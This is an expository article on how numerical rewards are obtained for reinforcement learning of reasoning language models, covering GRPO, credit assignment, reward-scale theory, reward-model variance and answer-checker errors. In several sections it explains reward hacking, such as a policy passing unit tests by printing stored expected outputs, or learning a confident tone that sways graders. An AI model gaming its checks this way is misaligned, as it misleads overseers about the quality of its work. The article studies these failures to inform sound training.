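# Obtaining Numerical Rewards for Language-Model Reasoning

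## How a reward trains a language model to reason

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working before they answer a question. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In arithmetic or programming, a computer can calculate the reward automatically, by comparing the final number with the correct one or running the code on test inputs. These checks don't work for a proof in prose, a legal analysis or a piece of advice, and how to score such work remains an open research problem.

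### Learning from attempts

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities and adding it to the text. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts existing text well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the second stage, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

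In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. A policy is a probability distribution over everything the model might write in response to a task. A sample is one complete attempt at the task, made up of the reasoning, called the chain of thought, and the answer. Because the policy draws its tokens at random, it can produce many different samples for the same task, some right and some wrong, and training depends on this variety.

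Training a model to reproduce worked solutions would be simpler, but written material seldom contains the reasoning behind it. An answer key gives only the final answer, and a published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts. Companies can pay people to write down their reasoning, but *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) argues that such traces are hard to collect at scale, introduce human biases and limit the model to the level of the people who wrote them.

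Reinforcement learning needs only a task and a way to score the model's output. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that, unlike in pretraining, the dataset supplies only prompts and the training system has to generate the signal itself. Imitation still has a role. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, places a stage of training on reasoning traces between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and considers it crucial for reinforcement learning to scale well.

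### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the average reward over all tasks and samples. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write this objective, and the direction in which to change the parameters, as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(q,a)\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\hat A(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)\big].$$

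Here *q* is a task from the dataset *D*, *a* is a sample, π is the policy with parameters θ, and *R* is the reward. The term ∇ log π is the change in parameters that most quickly raises the log probability of that sample. The factor in front of it, the advantage *Â*, is how much higher the sample's reward is than the average for the same task. Training changes the parameters in proportion to the advantage, making samples with a positive advantage more likely and samples with a negative one less likely.

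The second formula follows from the first. The average reward on a task is a sum over all possible samples, with each reward weighted by the sample's probability. Differentiating that sum gives terms of the form *R*∇π, and since ∇π equals π∇log π, the result is again an average over samples drawn from the policy. A developer can therefore estimate it from a few attempts. The estimate doesn't require differentiating *R*, so the reward can come from anything that returns a number, such as a compiler, a person or another model.

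The derivation gives the raw reward rather than the advantage. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward on a task makes the estimate less noisy and leaves the average direction unchanged. The average direction stays the same because the probabilities of all samples must add up to one. If a policy already solves a problem nine times out of ten, one more success carries little information.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

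Methods differ in how they find the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, uses a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward to expect from each point in the text. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a good deal of memory and computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did away with it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of that group serves as the baseline. For *G* samples with rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of sample *i* is

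$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the policy attempts a mathematics problem four times, and a program gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only the first attempt is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first attempt (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Other results work out as follows.

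| Rewards of the four samples | Advantage of each right sample | Advantage of each wrong sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | none |

When all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the task. The same happens with a task that the policy always solves. In both cases the formula would divide zero by zero, so the version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant to stabilise the standard deviation.

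This is a serious limit on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all 16 attempts in a group about 85% of the time, and all 64 in a larger group about 53% of the time. DeepSeek used groups of 64 for its 2024 mathematics model and groups of 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than earlier methods because it computes the advantage entirely by comparing samples within the group.

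Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This hardly matters when answers are scored only as right or wrong. But when a fallible grader assigns the scores, a gap of 0.01 that may be noise changes the policy as much as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

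The full GRPO objective also uses clipping to limit how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of the policy's outputs, and adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from an earlier copy of itself. Both make training more stable, but neither can correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

### Which part of an attempt earned the reward

Training adjusts the probability of each token, but when the reward arrives only at the end of a sample, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. If the one successful attempt in the example above made a sign error in its third line and corrected it in the ninth, training would reinforce both the error and the correction with a weight of +1.73. An attempt with nine sound steps and a slip in the last line gets −0.58 on every token, including those in the sound steps. Late in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first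 model in the *DeepSeek-R1* work, a sample could run to 65,536 tokens, all with the same advantage.

Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Averaging over many samples reduces it, because a sound step should appear more often in successes than in failures, so training should make that step more likely overall. But longer attempts require more samples. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared GRPO with PPO, whose critic can give different tokens different credit, in more than 1,200 training runs. One of their tasks was to control a simulated pendulum, with a reward only at the final step. With five actions per attempt, GRPO beat a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic, with batches of just four attempts. With 200 actions, GRPO needed batches of 65,536 attempts to match that version of PPO.

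Their language models showed a similar pattern. On tasks in a computer terminal that took up to 64 turns, PPO did better than GRPO with batches of 128 attempts, but GRPO did as well once batches reached 2,048. The terminal runs used only one random seed each. Besides requiring extra computation, PPO's critic can make systematically wrong predictions, and larger batches do not remove that bias.

Another remedy is to score each step of the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* included a variant of GRPO in which a trained model does this, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. The low score for an early mistake then no longer counts against a good later step. The method needs a reliable score for every step, which is harder to get than a score for the final answer.

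### Sources of the number, and how a policy can exploit them

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result, while a step reward is given for an individual step of the reasoning. Either can come from a checker, which is a program that tests an output by matching answers, running unit tests on code, or checking a proof. When no program can test the output, developers use a reward model, which is a network trained on human or expert data to output a score, or a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade the output.

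The policy gradient raises whatever number the scorer returns, whether or not that number tracks the quality of the work. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a program can pass every unit test by printing stored copies of the expected outputs, without solving the problem. Yang and colleagues describe the scores of reward models and judges as proxies for the intended objective, and warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Checkers also make errors, but usually narrower ones.

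### From human preferences to checkable answers

Reinforcement learning first became standard in language-model training as a way to capture human preferences. Lambert takes InstructGPT, OpenAI's March 2022 model, as the canonical case. OpenAI first trained the model on human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers, and then ran PPO against that reward model. DeepSeek's 2024 mathematics work still used a learned reward model. Its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

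In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* changed the direction of most open work. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without the usual imitation stage. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. A program determined accuracy by matching the final answer or by running code against test cases. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between designated tags. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large training runs and took substantial resources to retrain.

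The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers are single numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives, although no one had shown it how. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 samples each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

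DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote poorly readable reasoning that sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which had no answer to match. For the released DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back some imitation, starting from thousands of examples of readable reasoning. For general requests outside mathematics, code and logic, it used learned reward models, which are less dependable than checkable rewards. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

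### The growth of reinforcement learning

In early 2025, reinforcement learning still used little computation compared with pretraining. Lambert estimates that it used about 5% as much for DeepSeek-R1, measured in hours of processor time. For Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, reinforcement learning used more than 1.7 times as much as pretraining, with over 100 million attempts. Lambert estimates about four times as much for Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines. Processor hours somewhat overstate the shift, since much of the time goes into generating samples, which uses the hardware less fully. Still, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a similar shift for a coding model. The company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model and used more computation after pretraining than during it.

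Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their computation. In this estimate, reinforcement learning and other post-training grow from 5% of the total in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

In Anthropic's data, reinforcement learning appears to improve a model's capabilities beyond what pretraining achieves. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The comparison is rough because the evaluations ran under different settings and models also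 change in other ways after pretraining.

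## What a training reward must satisfy, and why reasoning tasks rarely supply it

A policy gradient can use a number from any source, but training on it improves reasoning only if the number meets several requirements. It has to express the goal as a single quantity, on a scale that suits the training method. Developers have to be able to compute it millions of times. It has to differ among the samples the policy writes, and it has to keep tracking quality as training raises it. Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer come close to meeting all of these requirements, provided the policy solves them some of the time. Proofs in prose, legal analysis and advice usually fail several of them.

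### One number for the goal

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the learner receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (complete records of what happened) and over lotteries between them. For a language model, a history is a task and everything the model wrote in response.

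A single number can represent such preferences only if they obey four axioms from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness means that for every pair of options, either one is preferred or the two are equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Independence means that anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in value, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. When all four hold, there is a utility function whose average ranks every lottery correctly. This function is unique up to adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.

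Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom for rewards that depend only on the latest step. It requires that putting the same step in front of two continuations either shrinks the difference in value between them by a fixed factor or leaves it unchanged. Without this axiom, one can still define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but calculating that change may require the whole history. This matters less for language models than for robots, because a scorer can read the whole text.

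A scorer that sees one step at a time cannot express some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent must take a different action in each state but may choose which action goes with which state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions must be equally good in each state, so the policies that repeat an action are optimal too. No reward based only on the current state and action can rule them out. Proofs present the same difficulty, because a proof may use either of two sign conventions as long as it keeps to one, and separate scores for isolated steps cannot express that rule. Abel and colleagues also drew random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they found some tasks that no such reward could express.

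Other goals break the four basic axioms, and basing the reward on the whole text does not fix this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. For example, a lawyer may have no view on whether a thorough memo is better than a clear one, without thinking them equally good, but a reward has to score both on one scale.

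Limits on average behaviour violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most useful medical advice with dangerous errors in at most 1% of answers. Policy A scores 5 for usefulness and makes dangerous errors 1% of the time. Policy B scores 8 but makes them 2% of the time, so the developer prefers A. Policy C, which refuses most questions, scores 3 and makes none. An even mixture of A and C scores 4 with 0.5% errors, while an even mixture of B and C scores 5.5 with 1%. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the developer now prefers the one containing B. No single reward can represent this reversal. A fixed penalty for each dangerous error would be a valid reward, but a useful enough policy could then exceed the limit and still earn a higher reward than one that stayed within it. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal in a small environment with two actions. *On the Limitations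 of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which step-by-step rewards can express three such classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

For most reasoning tasks, this requirement is inconvenient but can be met, since a developer can usually settle on some trade-off and express it as a number. It is harder to tell whether the sizes of the resulting numbers mean anything.

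### The right scale

Some training methods need only a ranking of answers. A preference loss, for example, takes pairs of answers with labels that show which is better but not by how much. Maximising expected reward also requires the sizes of the gaps between rewards, because averages depend on them.

Suppose a grader gives a worthless proof 0 and a complete one 10. A policy can take a cautious approach that always produces a partial proof, or a bold one that produces a complete proof half the time and a worthless one otherwise. The bold approach averages 5, so training favours caution if a partial proof earns 6 and boldness if it earns 4, even though both grading schemes rank the three kinds of proof in the same order. Few people who mark proofs or essays could say whether an improvement from 4 to 6 is worth as much as one from 8 to 10.

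A right-or-wrong reward avoids this problem within a single task, since there is only one gap between its two values, but the problem returns when comparing across tasks. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that writes slightly better on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better if the medical fix is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2. They prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from comparisons alone, because the same comparisons are consistent with different judgements about such trade-offs.

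Training on comparisons still makes trade-offs, but without any data on which ones people want. In one run with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that learns from comparisons, Whitfill and Slocum found that the loss ended higher than it started on 27% of validation prompts, although the overall loss fell. Statistical models of choice can estimate the size of a preference from how often people choose each answer, but fixing a spelling mistake and fixing dangerous medical advice would appear to be equally large improvements, because nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases.

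Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the comparisons. The labellers paid nothing, and the data came from general chatbot conversations, so the results don't show that experts could price the improvement between two proofs. GRPO would also discard part of this information. It divides by the standard deviation, so an improvement worth 100 on one task can get the same weight as one worth 0.2 on another.

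### Sampling in proportion to reward

When a task has many right answers, a right-or-wrong reward gives no reason to prefer a policy that finds all of them over one that repeats a single answer. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from this fact: every policy that is always right has an average reward of exactly 1. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a penalty of weight λ, the best possible policy is

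$$p_\lambda(y)=\frac{a(y)\,e^{v(y)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where *a*(*y*) is the starting model's probability of output *y*, *v*(*y*) is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The odds of every right output against every wrong one rise by the same factor, e<sup>1/λ</sup>, so the right outputs keep their original proportions.

A real network often can't represent this distribution exactly, so the penalty may fail to protect variety. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them right. Among the right outputs, the starting model's proportions are 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate policy preserves those proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives a single right output 88% of the time. When λ is small enough, the second scores higher on the training objective. This may explain why several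 studies have found that reinforcement learning raises the share of problems a model solves in one attempt but lowers the share it solves when given many attempts, sometimes to below the starting model's level. Dymetman supports this explanation mathematically and illustrates it with toy experiments.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the objective, and treats the KL penalty as merely opposing that loss. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward. The policy then tends towards probabilities proportional to the original rewards.

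Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are trained to sample outputs in proportion to their rewards. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) defines the target as *p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of all the rewards, so the ratios between rewards matter. If there are only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 2, the policy should produce them one-third and two-thirds of the time. Adding 1 to both rewards would change the target to two-fifths and three-fifths, but would not affect a method that maximises expected reward. Few essay graders could justify saying that one essay should appear exactly twice as often as another.

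Methods for language models usually exponentiate the reward, making the target proportional to e<sup>β*r*</sup>. Adding a constant to every reward then doesn't change the target, but the unit of measurement matters because a gap of one point always multiplies the odds by e<sup>β</sup>.

| Training method | What the reward must convey | Changes that leave the target the same |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from comparisons | Order | Any change that preserves the order |
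| Maximising expected reward | Relative sizes of differences | Adding a constant; multiplying by a positive number |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | Ratios | Multiplying by a positive number |
| Sampling in proportion to exponentiated reward | Differences in fixed units | Adding a constant |

When candidates can only be ordered, not scored, *Order-Preserving GFlowNets* (2023) learns a reward consistent with that order and samples candidates in proportion to the reward. GFlowNets can also sample chains of thought in proportion to the probability each chain gives a known answer.

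Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied this approach to reasoning models. Their starting point is the trajectory-balance loss,

$$\Big(\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta r(x,y)\Big)^2,$$

where *x* is the task, π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model and a small extra network predicts *Z*. The loss is zero for every output only when the policy is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>e<sup>β*r*</sup>. This is the same distribution as Dymetman's, with β equal to 1/λ, so in theory reward maximisation with a suitable KL penalty has the same optimum. The methods differ in how they approach it. FlowRL also divides the log probabilities by the length of the sample, because otherwise the gradients explode on long chains of thought, and it normalises the rewards within each group of eight samples.

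With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its lead was smaller. FlowRL averaged 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%, and GRPO beat FlowRL by ten points on one of the six benchmarks. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO when a language model graded the variety of their solutions.

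Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) then found in *GFlowRL* that the extra network contributed nothing. Replacing its prediction with random noise gave 36.2%, slightly better than the original. The network also destabilised training, with exploding gradients in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL instead estimates log *Z* by averaging over the group of samples that GRPO-style training already draws, and it limits the influence of outliers. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 40.9% on the same mathematics benchmarks. A judge rated its variety 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.64 for FlowRL, 1.21 for GRPO and 1.15 for PPO. It also trained stably on a 235-billion-parameter model, on which FlowRL failed to converge, but it beat GRPO there by only 83.4% to 82.4%.

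These gains don't show that the policies sample in proportion to reward. Normalising rewards within a group changes their scale from task to task. The gap between right and wrong is 3.0 standard deviations when one of eight samples is right, but 2.0 when four are. Dividing by length has a larger effect. For two samples of 1,000 tokens each, the exponent at zero loss is 1,000 times larger, so with FlowRL's β of 15, a reward gap of 0.01 corresponds to odds of e<sup>150</sup>. This matters little when answers are scored only as right or wrong, since all right answers earn the same reward, but with graded scores the target amounts to picking the top-scoring answer. In shorter runs, GFlowRL's accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as β went from 1 to 15, even though that change should have greatly altered the target distribution. The benefit may therefore come more from the shape of the loss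 and from stable updates than from accurate proportional sampling.

### Millions of scores

Reinforcement learning needs a new score for every sample, because the policy keeps changing and its old samples soon cease to represent it. A modest run might make 1,000 updates, each with 128 tasks and 16 samples per task. That comes to

$$1{,}000\times128\times16=2{,}048{,}000\ \text{scores}.$$

If an expert spent five minutes grading each attempt, the run would need about 170,000 hours of expert time, or 85 people working full-time for a year. Five minutes is more than enough to grade a short calculation but far too little for a research proof or a legal opinion. At the same rate, grading the 5.3 million attempts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have taken about 440,000 hours, and grading the 100 million attempts behind Reflection AI's Beam would have taken more than 8 million.

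Hiring more people doesn't remove the delay. Each update in the example needs 2,048 scores before the next can begin. A hundred experts working in parallel would need about 1.7 hours per update, and 1,000 updates would take 71 days of round-the-clock scoring. A program that compares final answers scores each sample in a fraction of a second.

Human judgement therefore has to reach the policy through a reward model or a judge, either of which can make mistakes. A reward model is trained on far fewer labels than there are samples to score. Whitfill and Slocum's 25,000 judgements would cover just over 1% of the samples in the modest run. For tasks with delayed results, such as forecasts that take months to resolve, there is also no way to get the score in time, no matter how much money is spent.

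### Differences among the policy's own samples

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that rewards which are nearly equal cause trouble too, even when they rank every answer correctly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues looked instead at the variance of the rewards over the answers that the policy is likely to give:

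$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the time that plain policy-gradient training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If v is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. It follows from the way a language model turns its internal scores into probabilities, which makes the gradient of the average reward shrink as the variance shrinks. The higher derivatives also shrink, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

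A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give all the likely answers almost the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it strongly favours a single good answer. A reward model that separates the answers of one policy may give nearly equal scores to all the answers of another, so no ranking of reward models can hold for every policy.

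To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on general chat prompts, using a high-quality reward model's scores as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They then trained five imperfect reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between answers' true rewards without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the imperfect models. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the imperfect models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with an imperfect model even raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself, whose variance was 0.26.

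After one pass, variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on answers from elsewhere. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlations may not hold in general.

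High variance doesn't make up for an inaccurate reward. With longer training, the imperfect models' gains in true reward levelled off sooner and could reverse. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but it didn't produce the largest rise in true reward because the model was inaccurate. When a developer uses a scorer only to pick the best of several finished answers, only its accuracy matters, because the answers just need to be ranked correctly.

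Rewards for hard reasoning tasks tend to fail this requirement. A checker gives 0 to every attempt at a problem the policy can't yet solve, and a cautious grader might give 3 out of 10 to every unfinished proof, including the one with the decisive idea. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps between rewards but also enlarges the grader's noise.

### Staying valid under optimisation

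A reward can agree with the true goal on the answers a policy gives at the start of training and diverge from it later. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this divergence is impossible. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the rewards are unhackable, an increase in one never comes with a decrease in the other.

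Their first example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy reward that counts just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts just the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in the rooms' value depends on how large they are. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, it does, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

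Language models choose their outputs at random, and for such policies the condition becomes far stricter. If we consider every possible stochastic policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, leaving aside pairs that rank all policies identically. The reason is that average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y).$$

Moving a little probability from one output to another therefore changes each average by an amount that doesn't depend on the starting policy. Unless the two rewards rank every pair of outputs the same way, some small shift of probability raises one average and lowers the other.

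Suppose, for example, that a complete proof is truly worth 1, a partial proof 0.6 and a bluff 0, while a grader gives them 1, 0.3 and 0. The grader ranks every output correctly. But if training moves two percentage points of probability away from partial proofs, one to complete proofs and one to bluffs, the grader's average rises by 0.004 while the true average falls by 0.002. Correct ranking is therefore not enough for training by expected reward, because training can also exploit errors in the sizes of the gaps between scores.

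Restricting the set of policies can restore safety. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true reward's ranking. The cleaning robot, with its eight combinations of rooms, has such a finite set. Considering only policies that score well, or only those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because these sets still allow small shifts of probability in every direction. A KL penalty doesn't restore safety either. It can limit how far the true reward falls by keeping the policy near the starting model, but harmful shifts are still possible within that range. A developer can also limit the amount of optimisation, as DeepSeek did with the preference-based rewards for DeepSeek-R1.

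Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the harmful change is tiny or training would never find it. A hackable proxy offers no guarantee, but training on it won't necessarily go wrong. They cite earlier experiments with hand-built proxies in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem doesn't establish how far training can go before the harmful shifts outweigh the useful ones, which is the practical question for reasoning tasks.

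### Why reasoning tasks lack such a number

The most basic obstacle is that many tasks have more than one good answer. A competition problem may have dozens of valid solutions, but they all end in the same number, which a program can compare with a stored reference answer. However, two correct proofs of a theorem may share few sentences, and two good pieces of advice may recommend different things. Comparing such answers with a single reference marks some good ones as wrong, and deciding whether a different answer is just as good requires the judgement that the reward was supposed to replace.

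Quality also has several dimensions, but training needs a single number. A medical answer, for example, should be accurate, complete, clear and suitably cautious. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton have argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, disputes that this is the best general approach. Weighted sums work in practice, but someone has to choose the weights, and the policy will improve whichever dimensions are easiest to raise. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that preference-based measures often reward length and polished style while leaving factual errors in place.

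Intermediate steps rarely come with ground truth. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the lack of annotated reasoning steps as a weakness of training on checkable rewards. Even with unlimited annotators, it isn't obvious how to score a step, because its value depends on what the policy does next. A step can be true without helping to solve the problem, or fail but reveal the approach that works. Scoring every step also multiplies the number of scores needed, to about 41 million for the modest run above at 20 steps per sample.

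The last cause is that the grader may be weaker than the model it grades. Reward models face this problem even when they imitate human judgement well at first. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and that training moves the policy towards texts unlike the reward model's training data. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and small changes of wording can alter its scores considerably. Human experts have similar trouble with arguments at the edge of their competence. If they can't tell a sound proof from a subtly flawed one, they give both the same score and the policy learns nothing from the difference. If a confident tone sways them, the policy learns to sound confident. Some tasks avoid this problem because checking is much easier than solving. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two factors to confirm a factorisation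 that took days to find. But finding the gap in a long prose argument can take nearly as much expertise as writing it.

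## Checking the final answer, and what checker errors do to training

The three main kinds of checker are answer matchers, unit tests and proof checkers. Any of them can reward a wrong output (a false positive) or fail to reward a correct one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the damage to training depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

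### Matching answers

An answer matcher first extracts the final answer from the sample, usually by finding a box or set phrase that the prompt specifies. It then normalises the answer by removing spaces and formatting commands and putting fractions into a common form. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer character by character, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions that software tries to reduce to the same form.

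A checker can reject a correct answer at any of these stages. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a matcher that marks 12/36 wrong because the reference answer is 1/3. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a matcher that rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4.

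How often a checker accepts correct answers depends heavily on the software and its settings. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four widely used configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers they were supposed to handle. The two lowest figures came from different settings of the same library, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answers. Whitespace and punctuation, rather than mathematics, caused 93% of the failures in the library's default setting.

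The configuration that scored 87.3% accepted every right answer it could parse but crashed on the right answers it couldn't parse. It also allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

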